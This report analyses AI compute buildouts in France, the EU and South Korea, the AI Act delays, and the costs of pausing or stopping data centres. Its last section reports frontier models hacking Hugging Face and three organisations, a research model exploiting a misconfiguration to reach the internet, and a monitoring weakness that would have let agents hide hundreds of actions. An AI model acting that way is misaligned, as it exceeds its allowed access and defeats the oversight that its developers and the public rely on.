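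In a review on 30 January 2026, the government said it had found 63 suitable sites, 26 of them with a company ready to invest, according to Clubic's *Datacenters*. Developers wanted 28.6 gigawatts of power, but only projects totalling 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth, had both land and a firm commitment to connect to the grid. More than three-quarters of the companies that had made announcements had secured land or nearly done so, which is better than Stargate UK had managed when OpenAI paused it. LeMagIT's *Datacenters pour l'IA* reports that about ten of the 13 operators that had made promises a year earlier now had building plans. None of these figures measures how many machines were running.

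Escaudain, an old steelworks site, was among the sites furthest along. Data4, a French company owned by Brookfield, plans four data centres there totalling 700 megawatts. In June 2026 local officials were signing an agreement to sell Data4 the land, and the company still had to apply for planning permission. LeMagIT reports that Amazon had been expected to buy the site for ordinary cloud services until the authorities apparently pressed for an AI project. If so, the government's enthusiasm for AI changed the site's planned use.

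Macron's government has kept announcing investment totals. In November it presented 273 projects worth €42.5 billion across the whole economy, but only 81 of them, worth €14.9 billion, were new, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026). The largest new data centre plan was a €3 billion joint venture between the telecoms company Orange and the asset manager Morrison. On 3 December Macron said that more than 10 gigawatts of data centres were in the pipeline (Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026)). That figure could include projects at almost any stage of planning, so it would be hard to show that the government had failed to deliver on it.

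In Paris he had promised to build data centres the way France rebuilt Notre-Dame, with simpler procedures and one person in charge. That promise was followed by a law of 26 May 2026 that lets data centres qualify as projects of "major national interest", which means faster procedures, lighter consultation and building permits issued by the state, according to Nous Président !'s *Plan DATA CENTERS* (2026), a campaign document by the left-wing presidential candidate François Ruffin. Mayors therefore have less power to block a site than the land commissioner had in New Mexico. The law makes it harder to restrain building, whether or not a president has announced the site.

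### Von der Leyen's gigafactories

The day after Macron's speech, von der Leyen launched InvestAI at the same summit. She said it would mobilise €200 billion, with €50 billion from the EU and the rest from "providers, investors and industry" (Fortune, 2025). The private €150 billion came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of large European companies and their investors.

The plan included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each, for training very large models. If they used as much power per chip as is planned for Loughton, the four sites would use about 870 megawatts in total, less than xAI's Colossus 2 was using in September 2026. The sites would cost around $38 billion at Epoch AI's prices, so the fund would cover a little over half.

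The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a layered fund, in which investors take different amounts of risk. The EU budget would take on some of the other partners' risk. The Commission didn't say how big each layer would be.

Suppose a gigafactory costs €5 billion. The EU puts in €1 billion and agrees to take losses first, and private investors put in the rest. A new safety rule then reduces the site's value to €3.5 billion. The EU loses its whole €1 billion and the private investors lose €0.5 billion, or 12.5% of what they put in. If losses had been shared in proportion to investment, the private investors would have lost 30%.

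A fund like this gives private investors less reason to fight the rule. But the Commission enforces the AI Act, and it would be the first to lose money if it enforced the Act strictly. This conflict of interest is a concern because American regulators were more lenient with public power plants than with private ones. The EU's share would also come from existing programmes, including its research budget, Horizon Europe. Scientists who had given up grants for a gigafactory would be unhappy to see it idle.

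For now there is little to protect, because none of the gigafactories is likely to open before 2028. The Commission had planned to invite formal bids in late 2025, but the call slipped into 2026, and large sites take around two years to build. The smaller "AI factories", which the EU builds with member states around public supercomputers, have done better. The Commission had announced seven by the time of the Paris summit. In December 2026 its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, was promoting 19, according to Alliancy's *Au salon Adopt AI, l'Europe prêche la souveraineté*.

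### Which rules the EU delayed

The AI Act classes systems as "high-risk" if they help make important decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending or policing, or if they control the safety of products such as medical devices. Their makers must test them, document them and make sure a person can oversee them. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. All their developers must publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations.

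Most high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The final law took effect in July 2026, days before the deadline. It delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI inside regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law also tightened some rules by banning AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

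The EU didn't postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow them since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

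These rules are the most relevant to a site like the one near Paris, because such sites are supposed to train very large models. Instead of postponing them, leaders gave more time to companies selling recruitment software and medical devices, most of which could run on an ordinary cloud service. This suggests that leaders did not weaken the AI Act to protect their computing projects, since one would expect them to postpone these rules first if they had.

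The Act also does little to make European sites less attractive than foreign ones. A developer that wants to sell a model in Europe has to follow the same rules even if it trains the model in Texas. The law doesn't cap the size of training runs or let the Commission close a data centre. A developer forced to withdraw a model could still use the chips for other work.

### Who asked for the delay

Calls to soften the Act came from several directions, and they started before Macron had any sites to defend.

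| Who asked | When | What they wanted | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France, Germany and Italy** | November 2023 | Codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models | European developers needed room to compete |
| **Sweden's prime minister** | June 2025 | A pause | The rules were confusing and the technical standards weren't ready |
| **Heads of more than 40 European companies** | July 2025 | A two-year pause, including for general-purpose models | Unclear and overlapping rules |
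| **Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank** | September 2025 | A pause for high-risk systems | The EU should first understand the drawbacks |
| **France and Germany** | November 2025 | One more year for high-risk systems | Companies needed time to prepare |

France's resistance to strict AI rules in 2023 is hard to attribute to the €109 billion in investment, which was announced later. At the time, France was trying to protect Mistral, a company less than a year old that had hired a former digital minister as an adviser. That December, Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. He made a similar argument at the Paris summit 14 months later, calling for simpler rules and for Europe to "synchronize with the rest of the world". His desire to build AI sites and his dislike of strict rules probably both come from a fear of falling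 behind, so one needn't have caused the other.

Public investment can't explain much of the delay. The Commission hadn't yet opened bidding for gigafactories when it proposed the omnibus, so it had no unfinished gigafactories to protect. France had a financial interest in the campus through Bpifrance, but postponing rules for recruitment software would have done little to help that investment.

Late technical standards better explain which rules were delayed. A company can show that it meets the high-risk duties by following detailed standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. The Commission had asked for these by April 2025, but the work slipped into 2026. Without them, the maker of a medical scanner would have faced legal duties with no agreed way to prove it had met them. The Commission originally proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with the 2027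 and 2028 dates as a limit, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

Industry lobbying also mattered, though it isn't entirely separate from the missing standards, because many of the experts who write standards work for companies. The companies' letter of July 2025 came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, the group whose €150 billion pledge von der Leyen had announced five months earlier. That pledge may have given the companies some leverage, as Stargate UK may have given OpenAI. But the Commission rejected their request for a pause the next day, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on time a month later, even though Mistral had signed the letter. The companies did eventually get most of what they wanted on high-risk systems, where the missing standards supported their case.

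The effect of American pressure is harder to assess. At the Paris summit Vice-President JD Vance warned Europeans against excessive regulation, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. This may have made the Commission keener to show it was simplifying its rules. But America's largest AI companies had the most to gain from a delay to the general-purpose rules. Meta, for example, refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply with them. If American pressure had been decisive, those rules should have been the ones delayed.

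The evidence therefore suggests that late standards caused this particular delay, and that lobbying made governments readier to accept it. A case against Mistral would be a tougher test, because Mistral is Europe's best-known AI developer and a partner in the campus that Macron announced, and France's public bank has invested in it. Macron couldn't legally order the Commission to drop the case, but he could complain loudly, and von der Leyen would need his successor's support on other matters.

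His government is still pushing for lighter rules. At a trade fair in Paris on 3 December 2026, his Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, urged entrepreneurs to keep pressing politicians to simplify the rules. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the EU's AI Office, was on the same panel. Her office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

### After Macron

Macron can't stand in the April 2027 presidential election because he has served two consecutive terms. SoftBank's first three sites aren't due until 2031, so most of the construction will take place under his successor, who could reverse plans announced under Macron.

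Ruffin has said more about data centres than any other candidate. He wants a moratorium on "non-sovereign" ones, according to Batiactu's *François Ruffin propose un moratoire sur les datas centers non souverains* (2026). His plan would also abolish their fast-track status and stop developers building on farmland when a suitable industrial site exists. He criticises the plan to cover 70 hectares of fields with a data centre at Fouju, where MGX and its partners are building their campus.

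His moratorium could affect most of the programme, depending on what counts as sovereign. Kloetzli (2026) reports in *Data centers en France* that a National Assembly inquiry found that non-European companies account for more than 90% of the electrical capacity reserved for French data centres. She argues that politicians use "sovereignty" to justify sites that leave France dependent on American firms. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to temporarily cut off foreigners' access to its most powerful models. A data centre in France wouldn't have prevented that, because the order applied to the models.

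Ruffin's proposed law would also make data centres briefly pause non-critical work, starting with AI training, when national electricity demand peaks, to protect the grid. Operators would therefore have to be able to tell training from other work and stop it without disconnecting a hospital. A government worried about a dangerous training run would need the same ability.

The other candidates mostly argue about how France should compete. Gabriel Attal, the candidate of Macron's party, wants a tax credit for companies that adopt AI, and his ally Paul Midy thinks Mistral could rival the American leaders with €30 billion. An ally of Édouard Philippe, another of Macron's former prime ministers, said France should stay out of that race and concentrate on fields such as robotics, health and defence (Clubic's *Qui financera l'IA française, qui en récoltera les gains ?* (2026)). Raphaël Glucksmann,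 on the centre-left, proposes a European "Manhattan Project" (Dulin's *IA et réindustrialisation, faire de la souveraineté numérique l'horizon d'une rigueur utile* (2026)). Marine Le Pen, on the far right, talks about robots for small firms.

AI sites haven't become the national issue in France they were in the American midterms. Before the local elections of March 2026, Reuters found candidates in at least ten cities, including Marseille and Bordeaux, who opposed new data centres or wanted a moratorium or more openness about them, according to Știrile ProTV's *Alegeri locale în Franţa*. Attal, however, has called AI's small place in the presidential campaign "staggering" (Boursorama's *Attal juge "sidérant" le peu de place de l'IA dans la présidentielle*). Five candidates debated AI on 4 December, but the headline of RTL's *EN DIRECT* (2026) was about civil service jobs.

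So few voters are paying attention that a successor who never made Macron's promises might lose almost nothing politically by letting a site like Le Bosquel lapse. A president who wanted to go further could ask parliament to repeal the fast-track law, or to give other users priority on the grid, which a publicly owned company runs. Strengthening or weakening the AI Act would take much longer, because the Commission would have to propose the change, and the European Parliament and most of the EU's governments would have to agree to it.

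## South Korea: a national computing centre that changed its ownership terms

South Korea's government found a backer for its National AI Computing Center only after it gave up majority ownership. The search took nine months, whereas Macron found a new backer for Le Bosquel in barely two. The South Korean project is small, at about $1.7 billion, but it is the closest thing available to an experiment on ownership, because the ownership terms changed while the project's purpose and first target of 15,000 chips stayed the same.

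### The offer nobody took

President Yoon Suk Yeol's government began planning the centre in 2024. The science ministry announced the terms on 22 January 2025, the day after Trump launched Stargate. By then, the National Assembly had impeached Yoon for declaring martial law, and the ministry presented its plans to an acting leader, Choi Sang-mok.

South Korea was short of chips. The National AI Committee's February 2025 plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안*, counted about 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the whole country in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it had used about as many slightly weaker chips to develop a single model. The plan listed Stargate and Macron's €109 billion among the competition.

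Public bodies would own 51% of a new company and private firms 49%. The company would have 400 billion won of equity (about $280 million), and state banks would offer loans of up to 2.5 trillion won. Half of the centre's chips were supposed to be Korean by 2030.

The public shareholders would also have a put option. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* describes it as a right to demand their investment back from the companies with a guaranteed return.

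More than 100 companies took part in a government briefing, according to Financial News (2026), but none had applied when the tender closed on 30 May. The ministry reopened the tender on the same terms from 2 to 13 June and again received no bids.

### Why companies refused

The companies would have had to pay for much of the site without controlling it. Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*, lists their costs as construction, chips that lose value quickly, electricity, cooling and specialist staff. They would also have had to reserve capacity for universities and start-ups that couldn't pay commercial rates. Korean chips were another risk, because most customers had written their software for Nvidia's.

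Bizhankook reports that companies also worried that the government might designate the centre a public institution, which would have meant closer state supervision. An industry official told the publication that a company could invest hundreds of billions of won and struggle to recover the money if the project failed midway.

The put option would have let the government shift its losses to the companies. The public side would have contributed 204 billion won of the 400 billion in equity, and the companies 196 billion. Suppose the government then ordered a halt that cut the venture's value to 100 billion. Without the option, the two sides would have split the 300 billion loss about equally. With it, the government could have made the companies buy its shares for the 204 billion it had paid, plus a return. The companies would then have spent at least 400 billion won on a venture worth 100 billion,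 and lost more than their original investment.

The state could therefore have stopped the centre at almost no cost to itself, as long as the companies could pay. Officials presumably wanted the option because it would protect taxpayers from a bad investment, but it would also have helped them halt dangerous AI. Investors had good reason to refuse it.

The presidential election may also have contributed. Lee Jae-myung won it on 3 June, during the second tender, and an industry source told Asia Business Daily that some companies preferred to wait until the new government was in place.

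### The offer Samsung took

The ministry announced a third tender on 8 September 2025 with very different terms.

| | First two tenders | Third tender |
|---|---|---|
| **Public share** | 51% | Under 30% |
| **State's put option** | Yes | Dropped |
| **Korean chips** | Half by 2030 | Companies propose their own plan |
| **Public-institution status** | Possible | Ruled out |
| **Tax credit on investment** | 1–10% | 15–25% |

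The new terms also let the company choose its own services and prices. One consortium applied, led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, and including Naver, Kakao and the telecoms company KT. Because the government and many of the terms had changed, nobody can say how much the 51% stake mattered by itself. A bidder might have accepted a majority stake without the put option.

The consortium chose a site at Haenam, on the south-west coast, and signed the final agreements in May 2026. Builders broke ground on 3 August. The centre will start with 40 megawatts and later expand to 80, according to Herald Business' *National AI computing center to break ground in Haenam on Monday*.

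The centre was originally due to open by 2027. *‘대한민국 AI 심장’ 땅끝 해남서 뛴다* (서, 2026) reports that it should now open in the second half of 2028, after a new substation due that April. To serve users sooner, the partners will install some chips at an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027.

Samsung SDS has moved faster on its own site. It announced a data centre in the city of Gumi in January 2026 and had started building by early November, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*. The site will start with 60 megawatts and should be finished by the end of 2028. The government announced the national centre's terms a year before Samsung announced Gumi, but both sites are due to finish in the same year. Three tenders and months of negotiation over a joint company probably explain much of the difference in speed, although Samsung may have planned Gumi privately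 for some time before announcing it.

### Who could stop it now

Public institutions now own 29% of the joint company, Samsung SDS owns 30% and the other members of its consortium own 41%. The consortium includes the regional government, so the total public share may be slightly higher.

A 51% stake would normally have let the state choose most of the directors and decide what the site would run, but with 29% it can't do this alone. If the other shareholders agreed, they could also outvote the state on major decisions such as dissolving the company, which require two-thirds of the votes cast in a Korean company.

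The contracts may give the state more power than its votes do. Kim notes that the partners haven't published the shareholders' agreement in full, so outsiders don't know how many directors the state appoints or which decisions need its consent. The agreement could include a right to suspend certain training runs, but nobody has mentioned one. Even the split between public and private use is still undecided. At the groundbreaking, officials said the company and its partners would negotiate it later, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026).

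The government also has influence as a lender. The centre's budget is about 2.4 trillion won, of which the shareholders have put in 0.4 trillion. If state banks lent all the rest, the state would have supplied about 88% of the money while holding 29% of the shares. It could slow construction by refusing to lend more. But once it had lent the money, a rule that kept chips idle would put its loans at risk, giving the finance ministry a much stronger reason to oppose such rules than the 29% stake does.

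The government has more direct control over chips it pays for itself. In 2025 it chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to buy and install 13,136 of them with public money, more than the 10,000 it had planned to get that year. Under the government's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), a state agency would own the chips and the cloud companies would house them. The companies keep about a fifth of these chips for their own use, and 34% of a second round of 9,704 ordered in June 2026.

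Companies had refused to put their own money into a company the state would control, but they were evidently willing to work with state-owned equipment when the state paid for it and gave them a share. The arrangement also gives the government some power to stop a project, since it can decide which projects get its chips. It would still need the cloud companies to carry out the decision, because they manage the accounts and schedule the work.

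### 260,000 chips

In October 2025 Nvidia and Lee's government announced that the company would supply South Korea with about 260,000 chips. Up to 50,000 were for the government, and the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If they used as much power per chip as is planned for Loughton, they would need about 560 megawatts, 14 times as much as the first phase at Haenam.

There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many chips have arrived. The government has ordered 22,840 in two rounds, about 9% of the total, and 16,832 of those are for public projects. It placed the first order before the announcement. These figures also describe committed capacity, since they count orders.

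Private companies will decide whether South Korea gets close to 260,000 GPUs, and some have found the money for large sites. In July 2026 Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield agreed on a $10 billion expansion of Naver's data centre in Sejong, according to AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory*. That is about six times the cost of the national centre.

The government has avoided committing to a number of chips at Haenam. Officials told reporters in August that 15,000 was a target from the original plan and that they would adjust it to the market. Cost may be one reason. The June purchase came to about 214 million won per chip, including associated costs. At that price, 15,000 chips would cost 3.2 trillion won, more than the centre's budget. Newer chips are more powerful, so fewer could still provide the promised computing power.

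The target of 50,000 chips by 2030 is less clear. Herald Business describes it as an expansion of the centre, while Money Today treats it as a national total. A national total is more plausible, because 80 megawatts would run only about 37,000 chips at Loughton's ratio. With the target this unclear, officials would have several ways to explain missing it.

### A law without fines, for now

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's main AI law, came into force on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI. Providers of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, have extra duties. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in Europe's AI Act.

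The government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. After that, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. The ministry can order a company to stop breaking the law, but the fine for ignoring the order is also capped at 30 million won. A large developer would probably comply to protect its reputation and its government contracts, since the fine is too small to matter much.

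The Act would rarely restrict the Haenam centre. If all 15,000 chips were the B200 model in Samsung's bid, they would need to run together for about three months to perform 10²⁶ calculations. The centre is supposed to serve many start-ups and universities at once, so few users are likely to get that much computing time.

There is little reason to attribute the grace period to the government's plans to build AI infrastructure. The centre had no building when officials decided on the grace period, which covers every company in the country. Firms had also complained that they needed time to understand their new duties. The government's general enthusiasm for AI is a more likely influence. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the official plan for 2026 to 2028, includes both computing infrastructure and "AI regulatory innovation" among its 12 areas.

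The science ministry runs the computing centre project and also enforces the Act, a conflict of interest that could matter more later. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, led the groundbreaking at Haenam and used to run LG's AI research arm, which is building one of the government-supported national AI models. If a model trained on public chips broke the rules, the ministry would have to take action against its own programme.

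### Why the project survived

Lee could have dropped the centre with little political damage. When the second tender failed, he had been president for nine days, and the project had no site, partner or contract. A rival party's government had promised the centre, so he could have blamed that government for the failure. Labour was in a similar position when it cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer. Lee wanted the centre, so its survival is weak evidence that stopping it would have hurt him politically.

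The simplest explanation for why Lee wanted the centre is that the parties agreed on supporting AI. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching Yoon. In May 2025, a government Yoon had appointed requested money for the first chip purchase, and the Assembly, where Lee's party had a majority, approved it. All the major candidates in the June election made AI a central promise.

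Prestige helps explain the language. Lee pledged to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, a goal already in the February 2025 plan. That plan placed the country roughly level with Singapore, Britain and France, behind America and China. The "top three" target is less precise than it sounds because the plan combined several rankings, so a government could choose the most flattering one and claim success.

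The government also gave up state control and the guarantee of Korean chips, which a leader mainly interested in prestige might have fought to keep. It kept the word "National" and the 15,000 figure. Korean newspapers listed ministers, mayors and members of parliament at the groundbreaking, but not Lee. If he had staked his reputation on this building, he would probably have gone.

Companies were refusing to build the centre in the summer of 2025, so their interests don't explain why the project survived. Those interests do explain the new terms, and they now give the project more defenders. The Samsung group plans to spend 17 trillion won on AI data centres at the Haenam site, including the national one, according to *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 ‘AI 수도’ 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공* (한, 2026). The regional government expects the centre to create 19,500 jobs, but the planned building has 16,978 square metres of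 floor space, less than one square metre per job, so nearly all of those people would have to work elsewhere. The region also votes heavily for Lee's party, which gives him another reason to keep the project going.

Official papers from the summer of 2025 would help to separate these explanations if they recorded why officials rewrote the terms instead of cancelling the project. A dispute with Samsung would also help. If Samsung wanted to shrink the Haenam centre and the ministry paid extra to keep it at 15,000 chips, prestige would look more important. If the ministry accepted fewer chips but insisted on keeping the site open, jobs and regional votes would be a better explanation.

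A change of government would test the agreement between the political parties. Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so Lee will leave office in 2030. If a conservative successor cancelled the second 40 megawatts but kept buying chips, that would suggest that both parties wanted computing power but only Lee's party wanted this centre.

The first evidence may come sooner, as the ministry is considering help with finding customers and money for the centre's early operation, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *해남 국가 AI컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽 떴다…내년 일부 자원 조기 공급*. If Haenam gets help that Samsung's own site at Gumi doesn't, the government will be treating the national centre as more than another source of chips.

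## What private companies have paused and cancelled

Samsung SDS could shrink its own data centre at Gumi without asking a ministry, though it would still have to settle with its builders. In 2026, dozens of large private data centres in the United States ran late or never started, mostly because of local opposition or a lack of electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training that year for safety reasons. None of the governments described so far has ordered such a pause.

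### Counting the stopped sites

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or authorities had blocked, at least 47 large American data centre projects that year. The count comes from RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, which calls it conservative because it looked only at the largest projects, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*.

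RegLayer's count of 47 projects is a poor measure of restraint by companies because it combines withdrawals with delays and official refusals, and newspaper accounts don't give separate figures for each. They also omit the number of large projects RegLayer examined, so readers can't calculate what share the 47 represent.

Other trackers use narrower definitions. Relae counted 16 American projects that stopped after community pushback between July and September, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025 (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally refused seven, and zoning bans ended four. Developers withdrew the other five, some probably because they expected a refusal. In an earlier example, Google withdrew a data centre proposal in Indianapolis in September 2025 on the evening the council was due to vote.

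The dollar values are even less certain. Relae valued its 16 projects at $64 billion. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Heatmap Pro's figure for the same three months was about $130 billion, half of its total of at least $260 billion for the year so far. Both totals depend on incomplete data because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

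Relae and Heatmap Pro counted projects that met local opposition, so their counts miss sites that failed for other reasons. Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the American AI data centres due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, attributes this mainly to shortages of power and of electrical equipment such as transformers. None of these counts lists the danger of AI models as a reason for stopping a site.

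Companies have explained some withdrawals themselves. In April 2025 Microsoft set aside plans for $1 billion of data centres in Licking County, Ohio, but kept the land, saying that it was slowing or pausing some early projects. That October it gave up a site at Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing residents' objections. OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation for pausing Stargate UK, and Microsoft blamed the grid when it left Loughton. All four decisions came before anyone had installed chips. However, a company that expected less demand might prefer to attribute a withdrawal to local objections or the grid.

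### What a company still owes

Stopping is much more expensive after a company has signed its contracts. Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, said in an early version of its prospectus that it would spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report. About 80% of that spending either could not be cancelled or was owed even if Anthropic did not use the computers. Agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus leases on equipment from the chip company Broadcom, account for almost exactly that share.

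If Anthropic spends less than the minimum in its Google agreement, it must pay Google the difference. The Amazon agreement has similar terms, but Anthropic could cancel most of its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI by giving 90 days' notice.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes later figures from the public filing of October 2026, which calls Musk's company SpaceXAI. In a hypothetical case, Anthropic decides at the end of April 2027 to stop using Amazon's and SpaceXAI's computers permanently, having spent a tenth of the Amazon minimum by then.

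| | Amazon | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of the deal** | At least $110 billion over ten years | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| **Monthly spending** | About $0.9 billion on average | About $3.1 billion at full capacity |
| **Way out** | Pay the shortfall | 90 days' notice for most of it |
| **Still owed** | $99 billion | About $9 billion |

The SpaceXAI column assumes that the notice period in the early prospectus still applies after later changes to the deal, and that it covers the whole deal. Even if leaving SpaceXAI cost twice the figure shown, it would cost about a fifth as much as leaving Amazon. Both suppliers are private companies, so the difference comes entirely from the contracts.

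A short pause would cost Anthropic far less than leaving. The $110 billion is a minimum for the whole ten years, so unless the contract also sets yearly minimums, Anthropic could spend less during a six-week pause and more later. If it paused only its training, it might not leave any chips idle. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that training, research and internal use took at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026, while serving customers took at most 27%. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could sell them some of the time that a training pause frees. The main drawback would be slower progress on the next model.

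Some contracts also let the customer leave if the supplier is late. Anthropic can abandon a $45 billion agreement with Nscale, the developer of the Loughton site, if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines for a project in West Virginia. Nscale had 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans to have nearly 500,000, so it could plausibly miss a deadline. An executive who wanted to build less for safety reasons could wait for a missed deadline and then leave the contract without paying to do so.

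Delays can be more expensive for the developer. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner, is building a site in Texas for Fluidstack, which will supply Anthropic. Cipher needed more time, partly because Fluidstack and Anthropic adjusted the design. It got the extra time but agreed to pay the first $359 million of any cost overrun, and the changes required about $750 million of additional equity, Hindustan Times reports. A tenant can also owe rent on a site it can't yet use, which is the risk behind Oracle's notice at Project Jupiter.

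### Lenders, shareholders and postponed listings

SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, plans a huge site in Ohio for OpenAI but has never finished a data centre. It needs $174 billion to meet its commitments, and its contracts could bring in $430 billion, mostly from OpenAI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports that about 800 megawatts are under construction.

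OpenAI's warrants give it the right to buy SB Energy shares, so it would damage its own investment if it pulled out. Nvidia has guaranteed the residual value of about 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio site, which broadly means it will cover part of the loss if the assets are worth less than expected. The guarantee makes lending to the project safer and gives Nvidia, which already profits from selling the chips, another reason to oppose shrinking the site.

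SB Energy had hoped to list its shares in autumn 2026, but investors balked at a valuation of $50 billion or more. It is now considering waiting until December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Farrell's *Wall Street skeptical of data centre boom amid AI investment concerns* describes two energy suppliers in a similar position. Holtec, a nuclear company, paused its listing indefinitely, citing uncertainty about data centres as the main reason. Aggreko, which rents out power equipment, slowed its own listing partly because of rising interest rates.

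The cloud company CoreWeave lost almost a quarter of its market value in one week in October without having announced a halt, and one of its bonds fell to a price that implied serious doubt about repayment. Investors were worried about whether it could pay for everything it had promised to buy and rent. A company in that position might please its shareholders by building less, but its lenders would be harder to satisfy because it needs income from new sites to repay them.

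OpenAI's postponed stock market listing is the pause most clearly connected to safety. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026 because of what "is going to be required for safety and alignment", as quoted in Business Today's *2026 public debut*. But OpenAI had been considering a delay since June, when it had other reasons to wait, including a volatile stock market. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) notes that OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, so it must keep raising similar amounts privately. The delay also weakened investors' confidence in other AI companies, so one company's caution can raise the cost of building for its suppliers and rivals.

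### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the models' hacking skills. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. Both companies stopped some of their work, and several more pauses followed.

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
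| **July–August** | OpenAI | Part of the training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| **By late August** | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| **September** | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| **Late September** | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| **November** | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

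OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and customer products continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

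The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts estimated the computing for OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million. In 2025, OpenAI lost more than $15 million every four hours on average. The new monitoring probably costs more than the investigation, since it adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

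In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and sent teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

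GPT-6.1 Astra was to be the next version of OpenAI's flagship model. The company halted the release on 28 September because researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI could still sell access to the models it had already released.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, when a model learns its basic abilities from a very large dataset. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work was unfinished in January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work while smaller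 research runs continued. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

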